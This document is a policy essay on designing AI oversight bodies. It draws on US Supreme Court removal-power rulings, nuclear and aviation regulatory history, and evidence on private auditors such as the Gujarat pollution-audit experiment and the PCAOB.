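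Chief Justice John Roberts built the majority opinion on accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. Voters can fairly hold the president responsible only if he controls the people who use that power on his behalf, which requires being able to dismiss them. Roberts relied on Hamilton's complaint that shared authority hides who is to blame. He added that commissions shielded from the president often become more obedient to Congress, so they do not escape politics.

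The majority found that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces the law through its own hearings, and sues in federal court. It left open whether Congress can restrict the dismissal of officials who do none of these things, such as members of a body that only investigates and informs.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She warned that a president could turn these agencies against enemies and use them to reward allies. She also explained that the other safeguards depend on removal protection, because without it a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing the other party's members and can end a fixed term at any time. The FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans. Sotomayor admitted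 that nobody could be certain which system would work better, and she thought this was a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

Roberts's argument depends on voters seeing what the president's officials do. The legal grounds for the June order became public only through the press, and few people will base their vote for president on one halted chatbot. But an independent commission that wrongly kept a good medical model off the market for three years would never face the voters.

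Dismissals also affect the officials who stay. In her speech *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter*, Slaughter (2026) argued that her removal showed the president's own appointees that their jobs depended on obedience. She recalled Joseph Simons, the Republican who chaired the FTC in Trump's first term and reportedly refused to use the agency against political speech. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided*, however, argues that little will change because presidents already set an agency's direction by choosing its members and chair. That is fair for general policy but less reassuring in a case like the one Simons faced, where the president wants a particular company or speaker punished and his own appointee objects.

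### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, by five votes to four, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) left Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in her post. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that she made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that Cook was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it, and that courts could keep her in office while the case continued. He also held that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties. He did not decide whether the allegation was true.

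Roberts upheld Cook's removal protection even though the government had not asked the justices to strike it down. He reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented. She saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, because one holds that the president must control any agency that executes the law against private parties and the other exempts an agency that does so. She asked how history could support both the rule and the exception, and whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are connected to monetary policy. Her objection is hard to answer, because the Federal Reserve can seek penalties against banks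 much as the FTC does against shops, and the majority's history explains why central banks are old but not why they may fine people.

The Federal Reserve exception gives an AI regulator very little protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for founding-era precedents before they allow other exceptions, and AI regulation has no close precedent from that period. Congress could not safely put AI oversight inside the Federal Reserve either, because Roberts declined in a footnote to endorse new powers for it that have little to do with monetary policy.

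Even Cook's protection is mostly procedural so far. Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural", and in October he set up a committee of three administration officials to hear the allegations. According to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), the committee will meet behind closed doors on 14 December and advise whether there is cause to remove her. Her lawyers say she described both properties correctly, and they question the panel's impartiality. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that she will not take part unless the arrangements change.

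### What an American AI commission can be

In September the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed a five-member body for AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. He would like it to be independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably cannot make it so now. Most of the powers he proposes are the kind that *Slaughter* ties to presidential control.

| Power | Could its members have removal protection? |
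| --- | --- |
| Investigating and reporting to Congress | Possibly, if they do nothing else |
| Requiring companies to disclose information | Doubtful |
| Making binding rules | Almost certainly not |
| Imposing civil penalties | Almost certainly not |
| Issuing emergency orders | Almost certainly not |

Sunstein proposes instead that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. He accepts that nobody could enforce the promise. It would still make a dismissal more politically damaging, but it would constrain the president least in a crisis, and it would not commit the next president.

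Congress has firmer tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation, required procedures, minimum attendance and supermajority votes. Suppose the five-member commission needs four votes to halt a model, and three members belong to the president's party. If he fires the other two, the remaining three cannot issue any order. Firing opponents would then disable the commission instead of giving him control of it, which protects against a vindictive halt but not against a president who wants to spare a friendly company. If models needed approval before sale, the same firing would freeze new releases, and the industry would object strongly.

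Job protections for an agency's staff are weaker if the president can still fire its head. As an article in the National Law Review points out, the president can tell the head to remove a subordinate, and a head who wants to stay will probably comply. The Supreme Court also left unclear how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officers.

A more promising design would separate the people who establish facts from the people who give orders. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman argues for insulating the measurement of AI systems and leaving the decisions to politicians. Private verifiers would report to CAISI. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such verifiers. His plan is weak at CAISI, whose head the commerce secretary can replace as easily as Trump replaced McEntarfer. A reader commenting on the article asks what would make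 an administration honour a measurement it disliked. Nothing would, but the administration would at least have to act against a published result.

Congress could instead place the testers outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years and can publish findings but cannot execute the law. An AI testing office designed the same way would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court, although another article in the National Law Review describes the space that *Slaughter* left for such bodies as narrow. However, forcing a company to hand over a model looks a lot like executing the law, so the office might have to rely on voluntary access, as the British institute does, or on an executive agency willing to share its access.

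A protected AI panel's findings could still gain legal force through a court. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) describes a recent eight-to-one ruling on fines by the communications regulator, the FCC. The justices did not require a jury at the agency stage, because the fines took effect only if the company accepted them or a federal court enforced them after considering the case afresh. The case was about juries rather than dismissals, but the panel could work in a similar way. But someone would have to take an unwilling company to court, and *Slaughter* treats the decision to sue as the president's.

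### Europe's opposite rule

In some fields, European law requires regulators to be independent of political control, which American law now forbids. In case C-518/07, decided in 2010, the European Commission sued Germany because German state governments supervised the authorities that enforced data protection law against private companies. An EU directive said those authorities must act with "complete independence". The Court of Justice held that this ruled out any outside influence, direct or indirect, and that the mere risk of political influence was enough for a breach.

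Germany made nearly the same argument as Roberts, that officials must answer to ministers who answer to a parliament. The judges replied that a parliament can define an authority's powers, appoint its leaders and require it to report, and that courts can review its decisions. In 2014 they ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early during a reorganisation. The Hungarian commissioner therefore had stronger legal protection against dismissal than any FTC commissioner has today.

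The EU's AI Act requires less in most fields. National authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", which does not clearly stop a government from placing an authority inside a ministry. The Act is stricter for high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has no such separation. It is part of the Commission's digital policy department, and the commissioners take the final decisions on fines. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives them real protection against pressure from the French or German government. But commissioners also want Europe to have a large AI industry, and they negotiate trade with the United States, whose government dislikes the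 EU's digital rules. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, but outsiders would find it much harder to show that the Commission had quietly dropped an investigation to save a trade deal.

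## Separating safety regulation from promotion: nuclear power and aviation

A conflict of interest like the European commissioners' arises whenever one body must both promote a technology and keep it safe, because the rewards for promotion come sooner and are more certain than those for safety. It can arise without a corrupt official or a telephone call from a president.

Suppose a safety repair would delay a new reactor by a year, and that without the repair the reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. An official responsible for both energy supply and safety, who expects to stay four years, must choose between a certain delay and a 0.4% chance of an accident during her time in office. She will be tempted to let the reactor open without the repair. If she were responsible only for safety, she would get no credit for an early opening and would probably insist on the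 repair. But she might also insist on ten more, including some that were not worth the lost electricity.

### One agency for bombs, reactors and safety

For two decades the United States gave all these jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission. Under a 1954 law it built nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulating.)

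The conflict did harm partly through the research budget. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the main safety research programme, and its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used. But the commission's regulators needed better evidence on whether emergency cooling would work if a large pipe broke. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the commission's own laboratories said under questioning that they doubted the calculations behind its cooling rules.

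President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the commission on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The NRC took over safety, while weapons and the promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The NRC (2014) credits the split with making American oversight credible, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

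The split did not change habits quickly. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and about half the reactor's core melted. Nobody died in the accident, and little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, but engineers' warnings about it never reached the Pennsylvania operators. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Most of the NRC's first staff had come from the old agency.

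### A regulator inside the energy ministry

Japan kept regulation and promotion together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. It also attributes more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of the disaster, including the evacuation.

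Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed its own inquiry, which questioned 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA gave no specific instructions to fix the problem, did not tell the public and kept no records of its discussions. It also told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification for this. TEPCO had until June 2009 to check its reactors against new earthquake guidelines, but it moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own. When the earthquake came, the company had made none of the required reinforcements to the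 three reactors that melted down.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. This explanation is less convincing than the rest of the inquiry, because American officials in the 1960s failed in similar ways without that culture. More usefully, the commission found that NISA's lack of expertise led to regulatory capture, so moving the same staff to a separate agency would not have fixed the problem. It wanted the new regulator to publish minutes of its meetings with promoters and power companies, and to bar its staff from returning to the ministries that promoted nuclear power.

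Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, with five commissioners, and attached it to the environment ministry. The authority has shown that it can withhold approval. It allowed no reactor to restart under its new rules until August 2015, and in November 2024 it rejected one at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But in 2022 its staff met privately with officials of the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power, to discuss letting reactors run for longer than 60 years. The commissioners had not yet taken up the subject, and they went on to approve the change by four votes to one. A regulator can therefore have separate leadership while its staff still work closely with the promoters.

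Formal separation does not ensure good regulation, either. A later inquiry, by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets a task, the company passes, and everyone treats the pass as proof of safety. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the company choose the method. AI regulation could easily fall into the homework style. China's standard, which sets pass marks of 90% and 95%, comes close, and a company can train a model to pass.

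### Regulators and crash investigators

Aviation adds a third role, the investigator. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and certifies aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The NTSB dates from 1967 and was part of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, until Congress separated it in 1975.

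An early case shows that an investigator can be useful but may not be enough. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA, which then had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, settled for a voluntary repair that its head had informally agreed on with the manufacturer. On 3 March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation only in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

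The investigator's independence matters most when the regulator is at fault. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from airliners, and had not acted on recommendations to move them (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The FAA probably would not have published that about itself. In total, the NTSB made 74 findings and 50 recommendations (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026).

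The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but does not have to accept them. By September the board had judged 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. One of the 11 concerned equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The House and the Senate had each passed a bill to act on the board's findings but had not agreed on a common text by late July. An investigator that cannot enforce its recommendations therefore depends on Congress or public embarrassment, and both are slow.

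### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had no promotional duty when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

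The FAA's weakness was in how it certified aircraft. It let selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf that the company's designs met FAA requirements. Boeing paid these employees and could promote them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure".

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS went wrong, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed with a plan not to present MCAS as a new function,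 because a new function would have meant closer certification and more pilot training.

The House report came from Democratic staff, so other accounts are a useful check on it. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence. Investigators for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

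The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the aircraft, which met the requirements, crashed twice in less than five months.

The FAA cannot simply stop delegating. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A 2020 law instead bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. A similar principle seems right for AI, with a company's staff running routine tests and the overseer itself examining whatever is new and dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that overseers without the money to maintain their own expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps".

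An AI overseer will face even more pressure to delegate. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. SAFE AI's plan to place government evaluators inside the companies resembles Boeing's arrangement in that the evaluators would work alongside the engineers they check, but the government would employ them.

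### Did the NRC make reactors too expensive?

The FAA was too lenient with Boeing, but critics accuse the NRC of the opposite fault, blocking reactors that would have done more good than harm. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), makes the strongest version of this charge. It notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order blames a regulator that tries to protect Americans from remote risks and ignores the harm this caution causes.

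Regulatory delay can also lead to deaths. In a widely cited 2007 paper, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if it replaced coal plants with that death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 200 deaths. The number would be lower for modern coal plants, which are cleaner, and a reactor may replace gas or solar power instead. Safety agencies are not blamed for deaths from coal pollution.

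Studies of construction costs only partly support the charge that safety regulation made nuclear plants more expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues examined five decades of American data and found that costs rose even when builders repeated a design. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had assumed. Regulation can cause some supervision costs and delays, so the study does not fully separate its effects from those of bad management.

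In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor costs in seven countries and found that they had fallen in South Korea but risen sharply in the United States. South Korea also regulates reactor safety, so regulation does not have to keep raising costs. Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and that the study left out interest on construction loans.

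The two reactors that the executive order mentions are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The second reactor entered service in April 2024, and the pair cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The order's 18-month limit on licensing would have saved the owners a little over two years out of 16. The NRC also required the builder to strengthen the reactors' outer shells to withstand an airliner crash. Still, most of the delay came after the licence, from factory faults, poor planning and the supplier's bankruptcy.

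The order also limits the changes the NRC can demand once construction has begun. It caps the hourly fees applicants pay and tells the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation does some harm. It is one of four nuclear orders signed on 23 May 2025, which aim to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, according to the National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*.

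Deadlines are reasonable, and so is asking a regulator to count the benefits of what it regulates. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. But the order goes further and makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, half a century after Congress took promotion away from the safety regulator. If the NRC's leaders are judged by the number of reactors they approve, they will face the same temptation as the official with the 0.4% risk. Trump also dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the commissioners can hardly count on the law to protect them from dismissal if they disappoint him.

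### AI testers inside commerce ministries

Most AI testing bodies have a similar conflict between safety and promotion. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name in June 2025, he said it would evaluate and enhance American innovation, and he asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, so it can at least afford its own experts, which NISA lacked.

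The Commerce Department under Lutnick withdrew Fable 5 on evidence that Anthropic considered thin, so a commerce ministry is not always soft on companies. But a department that wants American companies to win may still treat them unequally, or hesitate to act against a dangerous model that is also the country's most successful export. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead use the Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work.

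The newest federal body also has to both promote AI and assess its risks. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America the world leader in the technology. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the force must write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February. Governments normally coordinate policy, and somebody has to weigh leadership against risk, but the force's four officials could use their position to choose which risks the report describes. The force would be more credible if CAISI first published its own assessment of the risks, without needing the four officials' approval.

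A former safety lead at OpenAI called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Sunstein prefers a commission with several members, like the NRC, to an agency with a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency, because a group deliberates more. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. His worry about White House control is reasonable after *Slaughter*, although private standards need someone to enforce them.

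*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the literature on domestic regulation as quite optimistic about borrowing from the NRC and the FAA. Both agencies' histories suggest more caution.

### A crash investigator for AI

The separate investigator may be the easiest part of aviation oversight to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU AI Act by creating independent investigation authorities and separating reports from liability. According to the paper, without separate roles, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

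American aviation protects reporting in two ways. Since 1976 pilots have sent confidential accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Lawyers cannot use the NTSB's reports as evidence in suits for damages. The nuclear industry also separated learning from punishment after Three Mile Island. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article by a member of its advisory board, praises the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for concentrating on learning and leaving punishment to others.

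OpenAI has said it wants to report its models' misbehaviour to the federal government, so some companies might welcome such a system. But a promise of leniency should not cover deliberate concealment, or a company could hide a problem and escape punishment by confessing.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that one government agency both find the cause of an incident and have the power to order the company to improve its security. This would be faster than the NTSB's method, under which a recommendation may wait years for the FAA or Congress to act. But the agency would sometimes be investigating its own earlier orders. It would probably be better to let the regulator order urgent repairs while a separate investigator has full access to both the company and the regulator. The regulator would then have to respond publicly to each of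 the investigator's recommendations by a deadline.

An agency that investigates AI accidents could be small. The NTSB had 437 employees in 2024 and covers railways, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft. It lets manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know their machines best, and an AI investigator would need the companies' engineers for the same reason. The law would also need to require companies to keep a model's logs and a copy of the version involved, as the equivalent of a flight recorder.

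### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear regulators oversee large machines that stay in one place. The United States has 94 working reactors, and the NRC stations its own inspectors permanently at every plant. It can track fuel by weight and monitor a plant's construction, which takes years. An AI model is software that can be copied in minutes, and if the model is open, the overseer may not know who has a copy. Inspectors can visit the data centres used to train the largest models, which are the closest physical equivalent to a nuclear plant, but a trained model can run elsewhere on far fewer chips.

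Aviation is more like AI than nuclear power is, because its regulator approves a design that thousands of aircraft then share. But aircraft designs change slowly, and everyone agrees that aircraft should not crash. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change so fast that approval before release is a moving target, and that people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. If approving an AI model took nearly four years, as licensing Vogtle did, the model would be many generations out of date by the time it was approved. A developer that updates its weights weekly would make about 200 changes in that time.

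An overseer therefore has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new examination. The 737 MAX is a close precedent. Boeing had it certified as a variation on a 1967 design, so much of the aircraft did not have to meet the newest requirements. This gave Boeing good reason to describe new features as small adjustments, as it did with MCAS. An AI company could similarly avoid a fresh review by releasing its next model as an update to the last one. The inspector general's recommendation that the FAA revise its rule on changed designs is still open. To avoid relying on the company's label, an AI overseer could run a short set of its own tests on every update and examine the model fully if its dangerous abilities had grown by more than a set amount.

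## Private auditors and who pays them

A government that cannot hire enough testers can require AI companies to hire them. Private assessors already check company accounts and ship safety, and most American plans for AI oversight now rely on them.

Somebody has to decide which firms are competent to assess an AI developer, and may license them. Somebody chooses each company's assessor, and somebody pays that assessor. The company then gives the assessor access, which may mean a few hours with the finished model or months with the company's staff, its records and a version of the model without safety filters. The assessor reports to the company's managers, its board, the government or the public. Somebody may then repeat part of the work to check whether the assessor did it honestly.

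Who chooses the assessor and who pays it matter most, because the company usually controls both. Suppose an assessor makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Its chemists find that a new model gives substantial help with a nerve agent. If reporting this carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, reporting it would cost the assessor $2.5 million on average. If the assessor hides the result, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out. A purely selfish assessor will therefore report the result only if discovery would cost it more than $50 million. If a public body repeats enough of the tests to raise the chance of discovery to 25%, a penalty above $10 million is enough. If the state assigns the assessor, reporting the result no longer puts the contract at risk.

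AI auditors have very few potential clients, so each one matters a lot. Rif Saurous, who works at the model-evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

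1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

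Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (KIOS, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it has no legal force. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company finishes its standards.

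Business Standard points out that the Accord has no common auditor or test method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not define who may be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from strict entry rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing.

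The third layer also covers less than it appears to, because the auditor assesses the company's controls rather than the model. In the nerve agent story, this auditor might well have noticed that the company had switched off its monitor for business customers, but nobody would have asked it whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

### Verifiers in Congress and California

The bills before Congress would have the government license private assessors. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the July version of that act, which would make the very largest developers retain licensed independent verification organisations for continuing assessments of their governance, monitoring and precautions. The Commerce Department would write the rules for these organisations. Under the MONITOR Act, an official would still have to approve each release after the verifier finished.

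California already has two such laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney (chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes), covers independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (chapter 178), creates a public registry of AI auditors. Nine days later, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) brought forward the work on both. It moved the Government Operations Agency's deadline for publishing criteria for verifiers under SB 813 from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the first tasks under AB 1405, whose registry was not due until January 2029.

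SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must set out how it will suspend or drop a verifier for conflicts of interest, poor work or weak cybersecurity. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, but if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof. This gives companies a reason to buy audits, and perhaps also to look for lenient auditors.

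AB 1405 is stricter about individual auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They cannot assess their own earlier work, and they must keep their records for at least ten years (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators cut the ban back to the period of the audit. That was probably a mistake, because visible job offers work well as a means of capture in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

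In November a panel convened by Newsom proposed compulsory assessment of major developers by licensed verifiers, who would send unredacted findings to the state, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. These changes would need new legislation.

| Arrangement | Who licenses the assessor? | Who hires it? | Compulsory? |
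| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Nobody | The company | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Department | The company | Yes, for the largest developers |
| California's SB 813 | State agency | The company | No |
| California panel's proposal | State agency | Possibly the state | Yes, for major developers |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. A court order from the 1990s required factories with a high potential for pollution to commission a private environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

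The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and published it in 2013. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other 233 they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
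- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the readings, about one in five.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors' reports were often false. For particulates (soot and dust), their readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded it, while the researchers' own measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully where the factory did not choose or pay them, so the false reports were mainly due to the arrangement rather than the auditors themselves.

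Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which would move a mid-ranked factory ahead of about 8% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of repeated readings and better pay. The factories also had a reason to care about truthful reports, because the regulator could fine them or close them down. Without that threat, the auditors might have become honest without the factories polluting less.

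### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Financial auditing has a much longer history, and companies still pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts from investors. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began looking into the company. At the time, American accounting firms checked one another through peer review, and Deloitte had just found Andersen's quality controls sound.

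In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace this system. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects the biggest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, so no audit firm can cut the board's income. The same law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

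Several studies suggest that the inspections helped. Inspections began at different times for different auditors, and in 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used these differences to study the effect of inspection. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those in countries that let the board's inspectors in were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and to report weaknesses in its controls, than those in countries that kept the inspectors out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that they tended to be the weaker ones.

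These measures are only proxies, since nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly. The inspectors' own results are less favorable. In 2024 they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, though inspectors deliberately choose riskier ones.

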